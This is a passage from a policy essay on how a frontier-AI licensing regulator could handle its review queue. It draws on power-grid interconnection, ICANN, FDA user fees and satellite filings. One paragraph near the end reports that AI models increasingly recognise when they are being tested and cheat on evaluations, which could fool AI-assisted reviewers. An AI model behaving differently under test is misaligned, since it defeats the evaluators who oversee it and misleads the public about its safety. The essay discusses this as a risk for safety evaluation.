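Developers in a cluster can also split the cost of equipment they all need. In a one-at-a-time queue, the project that first overloads a line may have to pay for the whole upgrade, while later projects use the spare capacity. Connection can still be expensive when costs are shared. New upgrade costs in the New England cluster ranged from nothing to $541 million per project.

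The most obvious drawback of batches is the wait for the next window. PJM dropped a 750-megawatt project in Virginia, planned by the nuclear company Oklo, from its current cycle, reportedly because Oklo had not shown that the project could ride through a sudden fall in grid voltage (Howland, 2026, *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). Oklo said that missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months. In September FERC refused to reinstate it (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). If PJM had accepted applications continuously, Oklo could have supplied the missing evidence and perhaps lost only the weeks needed to do so.

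Infrequent windows also encourage speculative applications. Suppose a developer will learn whether a project has worked just after a window closes, and each month of delay would cost it $20 million. If windows open once a year, applying now instead of waiting for the next one could save it $240 million. If filing costs $100,000 and requires no deposit, the developer breaks even by applying when the project has a one in 2,400 chance of success, compared with one in 600 if windows are quarterly.

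PJM had accepted no new requests for about four years before it reopened. Zhang (2026), in *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM*, attributes the surge in applications to pent-up demand. Some developers no doubt meant to build their projects, but none could be sure when they could next apply.

Finally, one difficult application can delay the whole group. If each of 20 applications has an independent 5 per cent chance of a problem that holds up the joint study, the group has a 64 per cent chance of delay. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) says that MISO planned for cycles of about one year, but they have taken three to four. MISO's 2022 group contained 778 requests, which together had more generating capacity than the region's total demand for power.

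MISO has since capped the size of the groups of applications it studies together. The 2025 group filled its limit of about 78 gigawatts, and another 31 gigawatts had to wait for the next. The cap makes each study easier, but applicants must again queue to enter a group. MISO also automated the first study, which cut it from more than two years to about 90 days without excluding anyone, though developers doubt the accuracy of the results.

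In November 2026, PJM proposed broadening its groups by studying new power plants and large electricity users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, objects that this would slow down both. He works for an association of corporate power buyers, whose members would have to join the larger queue.

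### Did the grid reforms work?

Queue size is an obvious measure of whether the reforms worked, though it may mislead. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026), an analysis for S&P Global, compares the capacity waiting in each region before and after Order 2023.

| Grid operator | 2023, gigawatts | 2026, gigawatts | Subject to Order 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
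| PJM | 424 | 31 | Yes |
| California | 363 | 182 | Yes |
| MISO | 241 | 271 | Yes |
| SPP, in the central states | 131 | 172 | Yes |
| Texas | 245 | 421 | No |

The rule covered the queues that shrank most but not the one that grew most. However, it also covered MISO and SPP, whose queues grew. PJM's queue shrank only briefly, because more than 200 gigawatts qualified for its first new cycle weeks after the June count.

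Cluster review alone cannot explain the differences because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, every region under the order except New England had switched to clusters before the order took effect. The order also introduced larger deposits, stricter proof of land rights and withdrawal penalties together, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. Some of the credit belongs to earlier rules, since FERC had approved PJM's own reforms in November 2022, eight months before it issued the order. MISO's changes under the order first applied to its 2025 group.

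The queues shrank partly because some grid operators stopped taking new requests. A closed queue shrinks as projects are finished or withdrawn, even if the rules for leaving it never change. PJM closed its queue in 2022, and California took no new requests in 2024 or 2025. New York removed all its remaining requests in 2024 and told developers to reapply, so its queue would have shrunk even if many of them had meant to return.

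Analysts also disagree about how much PJM's queue shrank. Campbell and colleagues put the queue at about 200 gigawatts in 2023, less than half of Wilson's figure. Developers withdrew about 151 gigawatts in 2024 and 2025, which fits the lower figure better. The 617 new projects total 169 gigawatts, and up to 30 gigawatts remained from the old queue, so by the lower count PJM's queue is about as large as it was when the reforms began. However, the new applicants have paid deposits and shown that they control their sites.

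Market conditions changed too. Developers across the country added 603 gigawatts to the queues in 2025, less than they withdrew. ACORE lists the reforms, the end of wind and solar tax credits, permitting problems and a shortage of transmission lines among the likely causes. In the year to June 2026, gas capacity in the queues rose by nearly 68 per cent while stand-alone solar fell by 22 per cent, according to S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026). Queue rules that applied equally to both are unlikely to have made one rise and the other fall by so much.

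Texas is a poor control group because demand from data centres drew developers there, and because the state has long let plants connect with fewer upgrades if they accept the risk that congested lines will limit their sales. Texas also shows why a queue should not be judged by its length. Campbell and colleagues found no backlog of studies there, despite the enormous queue, and 16.7 gigawatts had started up in the state since January 2024.

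California offers more direct evidence that stricter entry rules deter applicants. Developers filed 541 requests in April 2023, and the grid operator paused before studying them. When it made the same applicants resubmit under new rules in late 2024, it received only 255 complete applications, less than half the original number. Some projects may have failed for other reasons during the 18-month pause. The operator then used scores and regional limits to cut the group to 145.

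Similarly, about half of MISO's 2023 group left after a preliminary screening, just before a new automatic penalty would have applied. MISO credits the penalty, which probably did make developers decide sooner, but many might have withdrawn later anyway. Leaving before the main study still spares engineers work. Campbell and colleagues caution that the developers who leave may be those least willing to bear risk rather than those with the worst projects.

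The evidence that plants now connect faster is much weaker. In their June 2026 review for an industry group that favours further reform, Campbell and colleagues found "not yet strong evidence" that connection had sped up. Plants that opened in 2025 had typically waited more than five years, but most of them had applied before the new rules, so their wait does not show that the reforms failed.

The operators are completing more agreements. According to the American Public Power Association, California, MISO and SPP each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, but so did Texas, where Order 2023 does not apply. PJM offered 130 agreements covering 17.4 gigawatts at the end of the cycle in the earlier table. By February 2026, developers had signed 76 and PJM had filed another seven unsigned, but many of those plants may never open.

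The share of queued capacity with an agreement has risen above 22 per cent, which S&P Global finds encouraging. But the share can also rise when projects without agreements withdraw. If 400 of 2,000 gigawatts have agreements and 200 gigawatts without them withdraw, the share rises from 20 to 22 per cent with no new agreements.

Early results on study times are better. CAISO, California's grid operator, reports completing the cluster study for all 145 requests within the 150-day limit. New England's operator also issued its first cluster report on schedule. These results show that operators can study a filtered group on time, but they do not yet show that developers will build the plants sooner. The reforms have probably removed many doubtful projects, but nobody can yet say how much of that was due to studying requests in clusters.

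### The contest for places in a batch

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, tried batching without joint study. In 2012 it accepted applications for new web address endings alongside existing ones such as .com, charging $185,000 for each application. It had planned for about 500 applications and received 1,930.

ICANN intended to evaluate the applications in batches of about 500, which made a place in the first batch valuable. It invented a contest called digital archery to allot the places. Each applicant chose a target time and clicked a button on a website as close to that time as it could. Applicants with smaller errors would go into earlier batches.

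The contest rewarded fast internet connections and practice, regardless of the quality of an application or how soon the applicant could use the name. At least one company offered to compete on applicants' behalf for a fee. Applicants complained of inconsistent results, and ICANN suspended the contest in June 2012, about two weeks after it began, and abandoned it within days.

In December ICANN held a draw instead, with paper tickets at $100 each. It gave priority to names in scripts other than the Latin alphabet and drew the rest at random. It also dropped separate batches. Reviewers worked through the applications continuously and released results in the order of the draw. The first results came out in March 2013 and the last initial evaluations in August. A late place in the draw could still delay an applicant by months, but nobody had to wait for an entire batch to finish.

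This draw avoided the worst problem of the cellular lotteries because ICANN held it after applications had closed. Applicants could not improve their chances by filing more, and each had already paid $185,000, part of which ICANN would refund to those who withdrew. An AI regulator could use a draw to settle ties between applications that arrived together. But if it announced the draw before the deadline and charged little to apply, developers might file several versions of a model to get more entries.

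Most of the names did not affect one another, so ICANN could evaluate them separately. About 750 of the applications were for some 230 names that more than one applicant wanted. ICANN had to deal with applications for the same name together, but it could do so without delaying the others.

### What AI reviewers could share

Frontier models resemble the names that only one applicant wanted, because reviewers can usually judge each one separately. Reviewers could still save effort by testing several models at once. Suppose a release review takes 30 reviewer-weeks, including six of preparation that could be done once for a whole group. Five separate reviews would take 150 reviewer-weeks, while reviewing the five models as a group would take 126, a saving of 16 per cent.

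However, reviewers can get much of that saving without a filing window. Once they have built a set of tests for hacking ability, they can use it on each new model as it arrives, as long as they replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. They can also reuse secure computers from one review to the next. Reviewing models in a batch might make fuller use of those computers, but testing five large models at once could require five times as many machines, which would then sit idle until the next window.

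Threat briefings go out of date sooner. Intelligence officers could brief the reviewers once on what attackers are attempting, and the reviewers could use that briefing for every model in the batch. But a monthly briefing would serve a continuous queue almost as well, and officials would have to update it anyway if a new threat appeared.

Batching saves more in experiments with people. Suppose reviewers want to measure how much a model helps untrained volunteers with a laboratory task. They give the model to 50 people and compare them with 50 who have only ordinary internet tools. Testing five models in separate trials takes 500 volunteers, but a joint trial takes 300 because all five models can share one comparison group. Reviewers could not safely reuse last year's comparison group, since ordinary tools improve. A joint trial would also make the models' results easier to compare.

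A regulator has to weigh these savings against the effects of deciding on every model at once. If it approved five on the same day, companies might release them in the same week. Security teams would have to prepare for five sets of new abilities together, and the officials who handle incident reports would face a surge. The regulator could stagger the release dates, but then it would need another rule for who goes first.

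Fixed decision dates also reveal launch plans. If decisions are due on 30 September, rivals and investors can use a list of applicants to see who may launch in October. Withholding the names would help only a little with about five leading developers. If the regulator announced that four companies had filed, a leading developer that had not filed would know that all its main rivals had.

The most serious drawback is that a finished model becomes outdated while it waits for the next window. A developer that just missed a window might also keep training and submit a much stronger model to the next one, so reviewers would see fewer, larger jumps in ability.

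### Fixed windows or rolling review

Under rolling review, developers can apply at any time and reviewers start as soon as they are free. Suppose one team receives 20 models a year. With quarterly windows, the average model waits about 46 days for the window to close. The table is based on the assumptions that exactly five models arrive in each window, that joint review saves 16 per cent of the work and that all five decisions come out together. The rolling-review figures come from the simple queue formula given earlier.

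| Length of a separate review | Average time to a decision, rolling | Average time to a decision, quarterly windows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 35 days | 96 days |
| 17 days | 248 days | 117 days |

With 12-day reviews, windows are much slower than rolling review. The wait for the window alone would exceed the whole process under rolling review. With 17-day reviews, the team is so close to its limit that a small saving in work matters more than the wait. But the table understates the delay under windows because it assumes that exactly five models arrive each time. If seven arrived, the joint review would take 100 days and run into the next cycle. Hiring more reviewers would be a better remedy than windows, since it would also remove most of the delay under rolling review.

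Shorter windows reduce the wait, but fewer models share each review. With monthly windows, the average model would wait about 15 days, and a typical group would contain only one or two models.

A regulator could instead use rolling review and group applications only when they arrive close together. Any developer that filed within 14 days of another would share its priority, and the regulator would announce their decisions on the same day. In the earlier example of two rivals, developer A could get its decision 40 days sooner by skipping 14 days of safety tests. Under this rule, it would gain only 10 days and no lead over developer B. But if A ran its tests, B would wait until day 70 for a decision it could otherwise have had on day 40. The regulator would have to decide whether discouraging the race to file was worth delaying B by a month when B had done nothing wrong.

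Full cluster review would make more sense if Congress capped the total computing power that companies could use for training each year. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations and six companies submitted plans that together needed 1.5 × 10²⁷, reviewers could not decide how much to allow one company without considering the others. Waiting for a yearly window would also do less harm before training, because companies plan their largest training runs months ahead and would not yet have a finished model losing value. But missing a window could delay a company by a year, so companies would have a strong reason to file plans they might never carry out.

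## Review capacity, deadlines and missed deadlines

Deposits, readiness tests and filing windows deal with an excess of applications, but they do little for sincere applicants who are waiting because there are too few reviewers. In the simulations of PJM's grid queue, faster studies cut the average wait, but entry fees did not.

For frontier AI, the shortage of reviewers is better documented than the problem of speculative applications. The government already tests models with few staff, but there is no licensing queue yet.

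### What CAISI can handle

CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre dates from 2023, so it had averaged fewer than 20 a year. That rate is close to the 20 models a year that the five developers in the earlier examples release between them, but a licensing review would take more work than one of these evaluations. The review has to support a decision that a company may challenge in court, whereas nobody is obliged to act on the evaluation.

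CAISI has about $15 million in funding for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the agency to grow. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the funding gap at about eightfold because it leaves out the loan.

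The Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's budget needs by pricing the staff for each task that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the centre, at about $350,000 a person, including overheads. It put the cost at $26 million a year for a limited version that ran basic evaluations and $84 million for one equipped for every task. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a pending bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million.

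| Budget or estimate | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding, fiscal 2026 | $15 million |
| Pending House bill | $20 million |
| Limited version, Institute for Progress | $26 million |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Fully equipped version, Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million |

None of these figures estimates the cost of a licensing system. The $84 million includes work that a licensing office could leave to others, such as shaping international standards, and omits things the office would need, such as lawyers to defend its refusals. Only $13.7 million of it pays for the staff who would run evaluations and follow developments in AI.

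More money would not solve the problem quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The one it hired in April 2026 was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director, and it had stopped publishing its reports on models.

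### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers say they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of queries before they have asked everything they want to. Good tests have also become more expensive. One company that wanted to build a harder hacking test found that it would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against hostile governments.

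The list of published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* supports them. miclchen compiled it mostly from developers' own reports, with the help of an AI model and spot checks.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR, a nonprofit evaluator | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
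| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Many developers publish no testing periods, so the list can't establish a trend.

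A shortage of testers only partly explains these short periods. Testing is voluntary and the developer sets the launch date, so a tester that wants more time has to ask for it and stay on good terms with the developer. A licensing law could guarantee 20 business days per review, but models would then have to queue. A team that handles one model at a time can complete about 12 such reviews in a working year. Twenty models a year would need two teams, each busy about 80 per cent of the time, which is already enough to cause noticeable waits.

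### The export-licence office

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, already runs a much larger approval queue. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether companies may export sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips. The average application took 38 days in 2023 and 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg. The bureau handled nearly 38,000 applications in 2023. At that rate, lengthening the wait from 38 to 76 days would raise the number pending at any moment from about 4,000 to about 7,900.

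Speculative applications are an unlikely cause of the 76 days. The bureau approved 85 per cent of applications in 2023, and an exporter gains little from a licence for goods it has no plan to ship. Staff losses are the obvious explanation. The bureau has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff, and turnover among those who write rules and handle licences has been nearly 20 per cent. But turnover includes people who were replaced, so the number of licensing officers may have fallen by less. The staff figures also include departures well after the first half of 2025, which cannot explain the 76 days.

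The work had also changed. Permission to ship chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required matching investment in the United States, which officials had to negotiate case by case. The under secretary in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly insisted on examining nearly every application himself. If the bureau still received 38,000 applications a year, he would have had about three minutes for each, assuming he did nothing else in an eight-hour day.

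A review is only as fast as its slowest stage. If one official must sign every decision, hiring more licensing officers only adds to that official's backlog. CAISI could have the same problem if it finished its tests on time but the White House then took a month to agree on how to respond to the results.

### Paying for faster drug reviews

The FDA lacked review capacity in the 1980s, and Congress addressed this with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies paid fees, the agency spent them on reviewers, and in return it accepted performance goals. By 1997 it was to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. It later cut the standard goal to ten months. Acting meant giving a full answer, which could be a refusal or a list of defects. Missing a goal embarrassed the agency and weakened its case when the fees came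 up for renewal, but did not result in automatic approval of the drug.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The number of reviewers rose by about 77 per cent in the user-fee law's first eight years. The review-time goals and the extra staff arrived together, so these figures don't show how much each one shortened reviews. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) used changes in staffing over a longer period to estimate that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by about 3.3 months. It found that the number of staff mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

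When the FDA's fee programme for generic drugs began in October 2012, about 2,900 original applications were waiting, along with some 1,900 requests to change approved products. The FDA charged a one-time fee of about $17,400 for each original application still pending on the first day. Owners could avoid the fee by withdrawing beforehand, so the programme tested whether they were still interested while paying for new reviewers. The agency promised a first response to 90 per cent of the backlog within five years and met that target more than a year early.

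*Generic Drug User Fees* (GAO, 2016) found that the average first review took 26 months for applications filed in fiscal 2013 and about 14 months for those filed in fiscal 2015. But the first response was usually a list of defects rather than an approval, which the company had to answer before waiting again. An agency that promises only first responses can therefore report that it has cleared its backlog while many applications still need further review.

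Frontier developers could easily afford fees. If fees on 20 models a year funded the whole of an $84 million budget for CAISI, each fee would be $4.2 million, close to what the FDA charged for a full new drug application in fiscal 2025. A developer that loses $20 million from a month's delay would recover the fee if it shortened the delay by about six days.

Application fees would come from very few companies. With five developers, each would supply about a fifth of the regulator's budget, and the regulator would run short of money if one of them released nothing for a year. Charging per application would also give the regulator a financial reason to welcome more filings. A yearly charge on each developer would be steadier. Congress could also follow the drug law and allow the fees only while ordinary funding stayed above a set level, so that they added reviewers instead of replacing taxpayers'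 money.

### Approvals bunched before the deadline

Faster decisions are an improvement only if they are as good as slower ones. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the fee law took effect, the FDA's approvals of new drugs bunched in the last two months before the deadline. The paper compared what happened on the market to drugs approved in those two months with what happened to drugs approved at any other time.

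| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Few drugs had serious problems, so the confidence intervals are very wide and the data are compatible with either a small effect or an enormous one. The deadlines may also not be the cause, since a drug with a difficult safety record takes longer to review and so is more likely to be approved close to the deadline. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which must have been even harder to review.

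FDA staff replied in a letter to the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that their own analysis of agency records found no significant link between deadlines and safety. The researchers corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion. In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found both the bunching and the higher rate of safety problems. They suggested, based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. The bunching is well established, and the harm is likely, though its size is uncertain.

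An AI regulator probably couldn't tell from outcomes whether its deadlines were making approvals less safe. With 20 decisions a year and, one hopes, very few disasters, no statistical test could find the pattern. The regulator would have to look for signs of rushed reviews instead, for example by recording which planned tests reviewers dropped or shortened as the deadline approached. It could also allow extensions, as the FDA's rules do: if a company submits a major amendment late in the review, the agency can take three more months.

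### What happens when time runs out

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Deemed approval grants permission automatically. Deemed refusal treats the application as rejected, and the developer can appeal or file again. A limited extension gives the regulator a fixed extra period, usually only once. Referral upward sends the case to a senior official or panel that must decide it by a second date.

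| Result | Who bears the cost of a late review |
|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The public, which gets an unexamined model |
| Deemed refusal | The developer, which has done nothing wrong |
| Limited extension | The developer, but for a known time |
| Referral upward | The developer briefly, and an official who must answer for the decision |

The United States once had deemed approval for medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence of safety and repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still holding up the application more than a year later when doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects.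 In 1962 Congress replaced the rule with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it could be sold.

Kelsey's method shows how a conscientious reviewer responds to deemed approval. If an application is approved unless the reviewer objects by the deadline, a reviewer who needs more time has to find a defect in it. Developers would then get objections from reviewers who might otherwise have frankly asked for another month, and a tired or overloaded reviewer might not object at all.

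Deemed refusal avoids that danger but lets a government stop a product by doing nothing. Congress could freeze releases by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting to ban a model. Officials who disliked a company could leave its application undecided without giving a reason.

What should happen when a review misses its deadline depends on what the model might do. Suppose another month of review costs a developer $20 million, and the review would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the model were capable of causing one. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is capable of it is above one in 500. That chance could well be higher for a new model with much stronger hacking ability. It would probably be lower for a small update to an already reviewed model, and the law could safely let such updates go ahead when the deadline passed.

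### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation for the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or "bandwidth", the developer could release the model without penalty.

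The developer's duty to wait for the test lapses, but this isn't strictly deemed approval, because the developer never needs approval. The effect on an overloaded regulator would be similar, and in one respect worse. The proposal relies on publicity where a licensing system would rely on a veto, and an evaluation that CAISI has not finished may leave nothing to publish.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) makes the central objection that the requirement would bind least "when capacity is thinnest". Developers could then release a model because the regulator was too busy to review it in time. She recommends either funding CAISI to keep pace with releases or changing what follows a missed deadline, for instance to a time-limited extension. OpenAI would also keep developers liable for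 severe harm. Khan accepts that liability and disclosure may be enough for most risks, but points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

OpenAI's blueprint reasonably addresses part of this problem, as it would impose the duty only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A company should not lose months because Congress has underfunded an agency. But capacity can disappear after the duty begins. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while models improved greatly. The blueprint also doesn't specify who would decide that the centre was ready. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) restated OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules and presented the blueprint as the way to get them, without revisiting the deadline.

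### Why deemed approval rewards flooding

In an ordinary queue, a developer that files needless applications delays its own later models along with everyone else's. Under deemed approval, a model is approved if reviewers miss the deadline, so a longer queue benefits any developer whose model might fail review by making a missed deadline more likely.

The table covers the agency that can complete ten reviews a month, with a two-month deadline. It is based on the simple waiting-time model used earlier and the assumption that reviewers still finish reviews that have missed the deadline.

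| Filings a month | Chance of missing a two-month deadline | Chance with one more month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 14% | 5% |
| 9.5 | 37% | 22% |

Two and a half extra filings a month raise the chance of an unreviewed release from one in 400 to more than one in three. A busy autumn of sincere launches would have the same effect without anyone intending it, and the models released without review would be as new and capable as the rest. Extending the deadline by one month helps a great deal at nine filings a month but much less at nine and a half, so an extension cannot solve the problem for an agency that is close to its limit.

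A developer could also cause a missed deadline on purpose. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each review takes three days, and the agency reviews applications one at a time in order of arrival. On Monday a company files ten harmless models, and on Tuesday it files the one it is worried about. Reviewers spend the 30 days on the first ten, and the eleventh may go on sale unexamined. At $100,000 an application, the ten decoys cost $1 million.

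Deposits and readiness tests would not catch this company, because its ten decoys are finished models that it can release to get its deposits back. A limit on how many applications each developer may have under review would work better. So would letting reviewers take the most capable model first, though they would need a quick way to measure capability. The simplest protection is to remove the reward for flooding the queue. If reviewers miss the deadline for a model more capable than those already reviewed, the result should be an extension, followed by referral.

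Referral to a senior official also needs safeguards, because the official would lack the same evidence as the reviewers and would probably face more political pressure. The law could limit the official to three choices: release, release to a restricted group of users, or one final extension for named tests. It could also require the official to publish an explanation. If the regulator had to report every missed deadline to Congress, along with the number of reviewers it had at the time, legislators would at least see how much review capacity their budget had paid for.

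### Government testers or licensed auditors

One way to increase review capacity is to let private organisations do the testing, as the FRONTIER Act would. The bill calls them independent verification organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this approach draws on the greater capacity of the industry's specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to license them and intervene only in an emergency.

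Under the bill, an auditor would assess a very large developer continuously and could see its unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. A developer would never wait for permission under this design, but as Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, nobody would have to decide before release whether to block the model.

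Sexton compares CAISI with private auditors as possible gatekeepers. Government testers have clear authority and can use classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow and a president could pressure them. Private auditors may be quicker and more independent of the White House, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judge, which could lead them to approve models without proper scrutiny. He would accept either, provided Congress gives CAISI at least $100 million a year.

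Khan doubts that private auditors are needed. Governments usually license outside assessors when there are too many assessments to do themselves, as with the cloud-computing services that federal agencies buy. About five frontier developers would not create that much work, and there are hardly any qualified auditors yet. She concedes that the number of assessments could grow as versions and internal uses of models multiply. Her doubt seems right for reviews of whole new models. If the law also covered 200 updates a year, the case for private auditors would be much stronger.

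CAISI and private auditing firms would hire testers from the same small group of people. If 60 specialists can test a frontier model properly and an auditing firm hires 15 of them away from CAISI, the country has no more reviewers than before. Auditing firms add capacity only if their higher pay attracts people from the developers or persuades others to train for the work, and hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest.

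Licensing auditors could create a second queue. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* would require each applicant for a licence to submit its tests and methods, its procedure for correcting faults, its plan for keeping up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, officials would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. They would have 180 days to write the rules for this process, but the subsection on licensing sets no deadline for deciding an application.

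Suppose five audit firms apply for licences on the first day and one team needs two months to review each. The first auditor could start work after two months and the fifth after ten, while five developers competed for the auditors already licensed. Officials would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete, which could happen often in this field. A developer might then lose its auditor halfway through an assessment. The law could reduce these problems by allowing provisional licences and delaying developers' duties until a minimum number of auditors were working.

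California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, allows more time, giving a state agency until the start of 2028 to publish the requirements for designating such auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not oblige any developer to use one. Auditors can therefore seek approval before anyone depends on them, which is better than setting a deadline for developers and then looking for auditors.

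A third option is to use research centres that the federal government already funds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department appoint some of them, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors under the June executive order. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. The federation admits that adding another body between the developer and the deciding agency would take extra time. Appointing these centres is still the quickest of the three ways to add people who can already handle secrets.

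### Using AI to review AI

OpenAI's blueprint briefly mentions that assessors could use AI, and much of their work would suit it. The Institute for Progress describes evaluators trying different software around a model to bring out its full ability, then reading through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed. Lehane writes that OpenAI's agents can already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

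The work that AI cannot speed up limits the gain. Suppose a release review takes 30 reviewer-weeks, 18 of them spent building tests and reading results, and AI makes that part five times faster. The review then takes 15.6 reviewer-weeks, so the same staff can handle nearly twice as many models. Even if AI did that part instantly, the review would still take 12 reviewer-weeks, because trials with human volunteers, interviews with the developer's staff and the decision itself would take as long as before.

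Faster review also shifts some of the cost from salaries to computing. Khan considers the computing for evaluations fairly cheap because testers run a model rather than train one, and the Institute for Progress budgets for it at 8 per cent of staff costs and overheads. The testers who spoke to Axios say that larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. Both may be true for now, but a review in which hundreds of agents test a model around the clock would be much closer to the expensive tests they describe.

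Accuracy is the greater worry. Power developers doubt the accuracy of MISO's automated grid studies, but an engineer can check a power-flow calculation against the physics. A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them. An AI reviewer that missed the cheating would mistakenly approve the model faster and with more evidence that seemed to support approval.

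The regulator would also have to choose whose AI to use. The best tool for examining a new model may be the same company's previous model, which could miss the same flaws the new one does, or a rival's model, which would need access to the applicant's secrets. Running two tools from different developers on the regulator's own computers would reduce both risks. Reviewers could plant known flaws in some test results, count how many each tool found, and assign more of the reading to the tool that found more.

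## Keeping an approval: milestones, expiry and transfer

Extra review capacity shortens a queue only if developers do not respond by filing more applications. How many they file depends partly on what they can do with an approval. A company that can keep an approval unused for years, or sell it, may apply without firm plans.

A milestone is a step that a holder must complete by a set date to keep its licence. Expiry ends a licence on a set date, even if the holder has broken no rule. A transfer passes a licence to another company. Grandfathering exempts existing holders from a new rule.

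Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance of needing an approval within six months and a 30 per cent chance of needing one within three years, and that having it ready when needed would save $20 million. A six-month approval is then worth $1 million to the developer, and a three-year approval is worth $6 million. If the developer could sell an unneeded six-month approval to a rival for $10 million, its value would rise to $10.5 million, and a deposit of about $1 million would no longer deter the developer from filing.

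### Paper satellites

Satellites need radio frequencies, and those that stay above one point on the equator also need a position in orbit. On behalf of operators, governments file claims to both with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In some bands, earlier filings take priority. Oberst (2000) explains in *Paper Satellites* that filings for satellites nobody will build, known as "paper satellites", slow the processing of real ones.

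Sung (2004), in *ITU's Cost Recovery*, traces the practice to Tonga, which in the mid-1980s began claiming far more orbital positions than it needed in order to lease them out. Others copied it, so operators with real plans had to file for extra positions to be sure of getting some. Lyall (1996), in *Paralysis by Phantom*, warned that the whole procedure might stop working.

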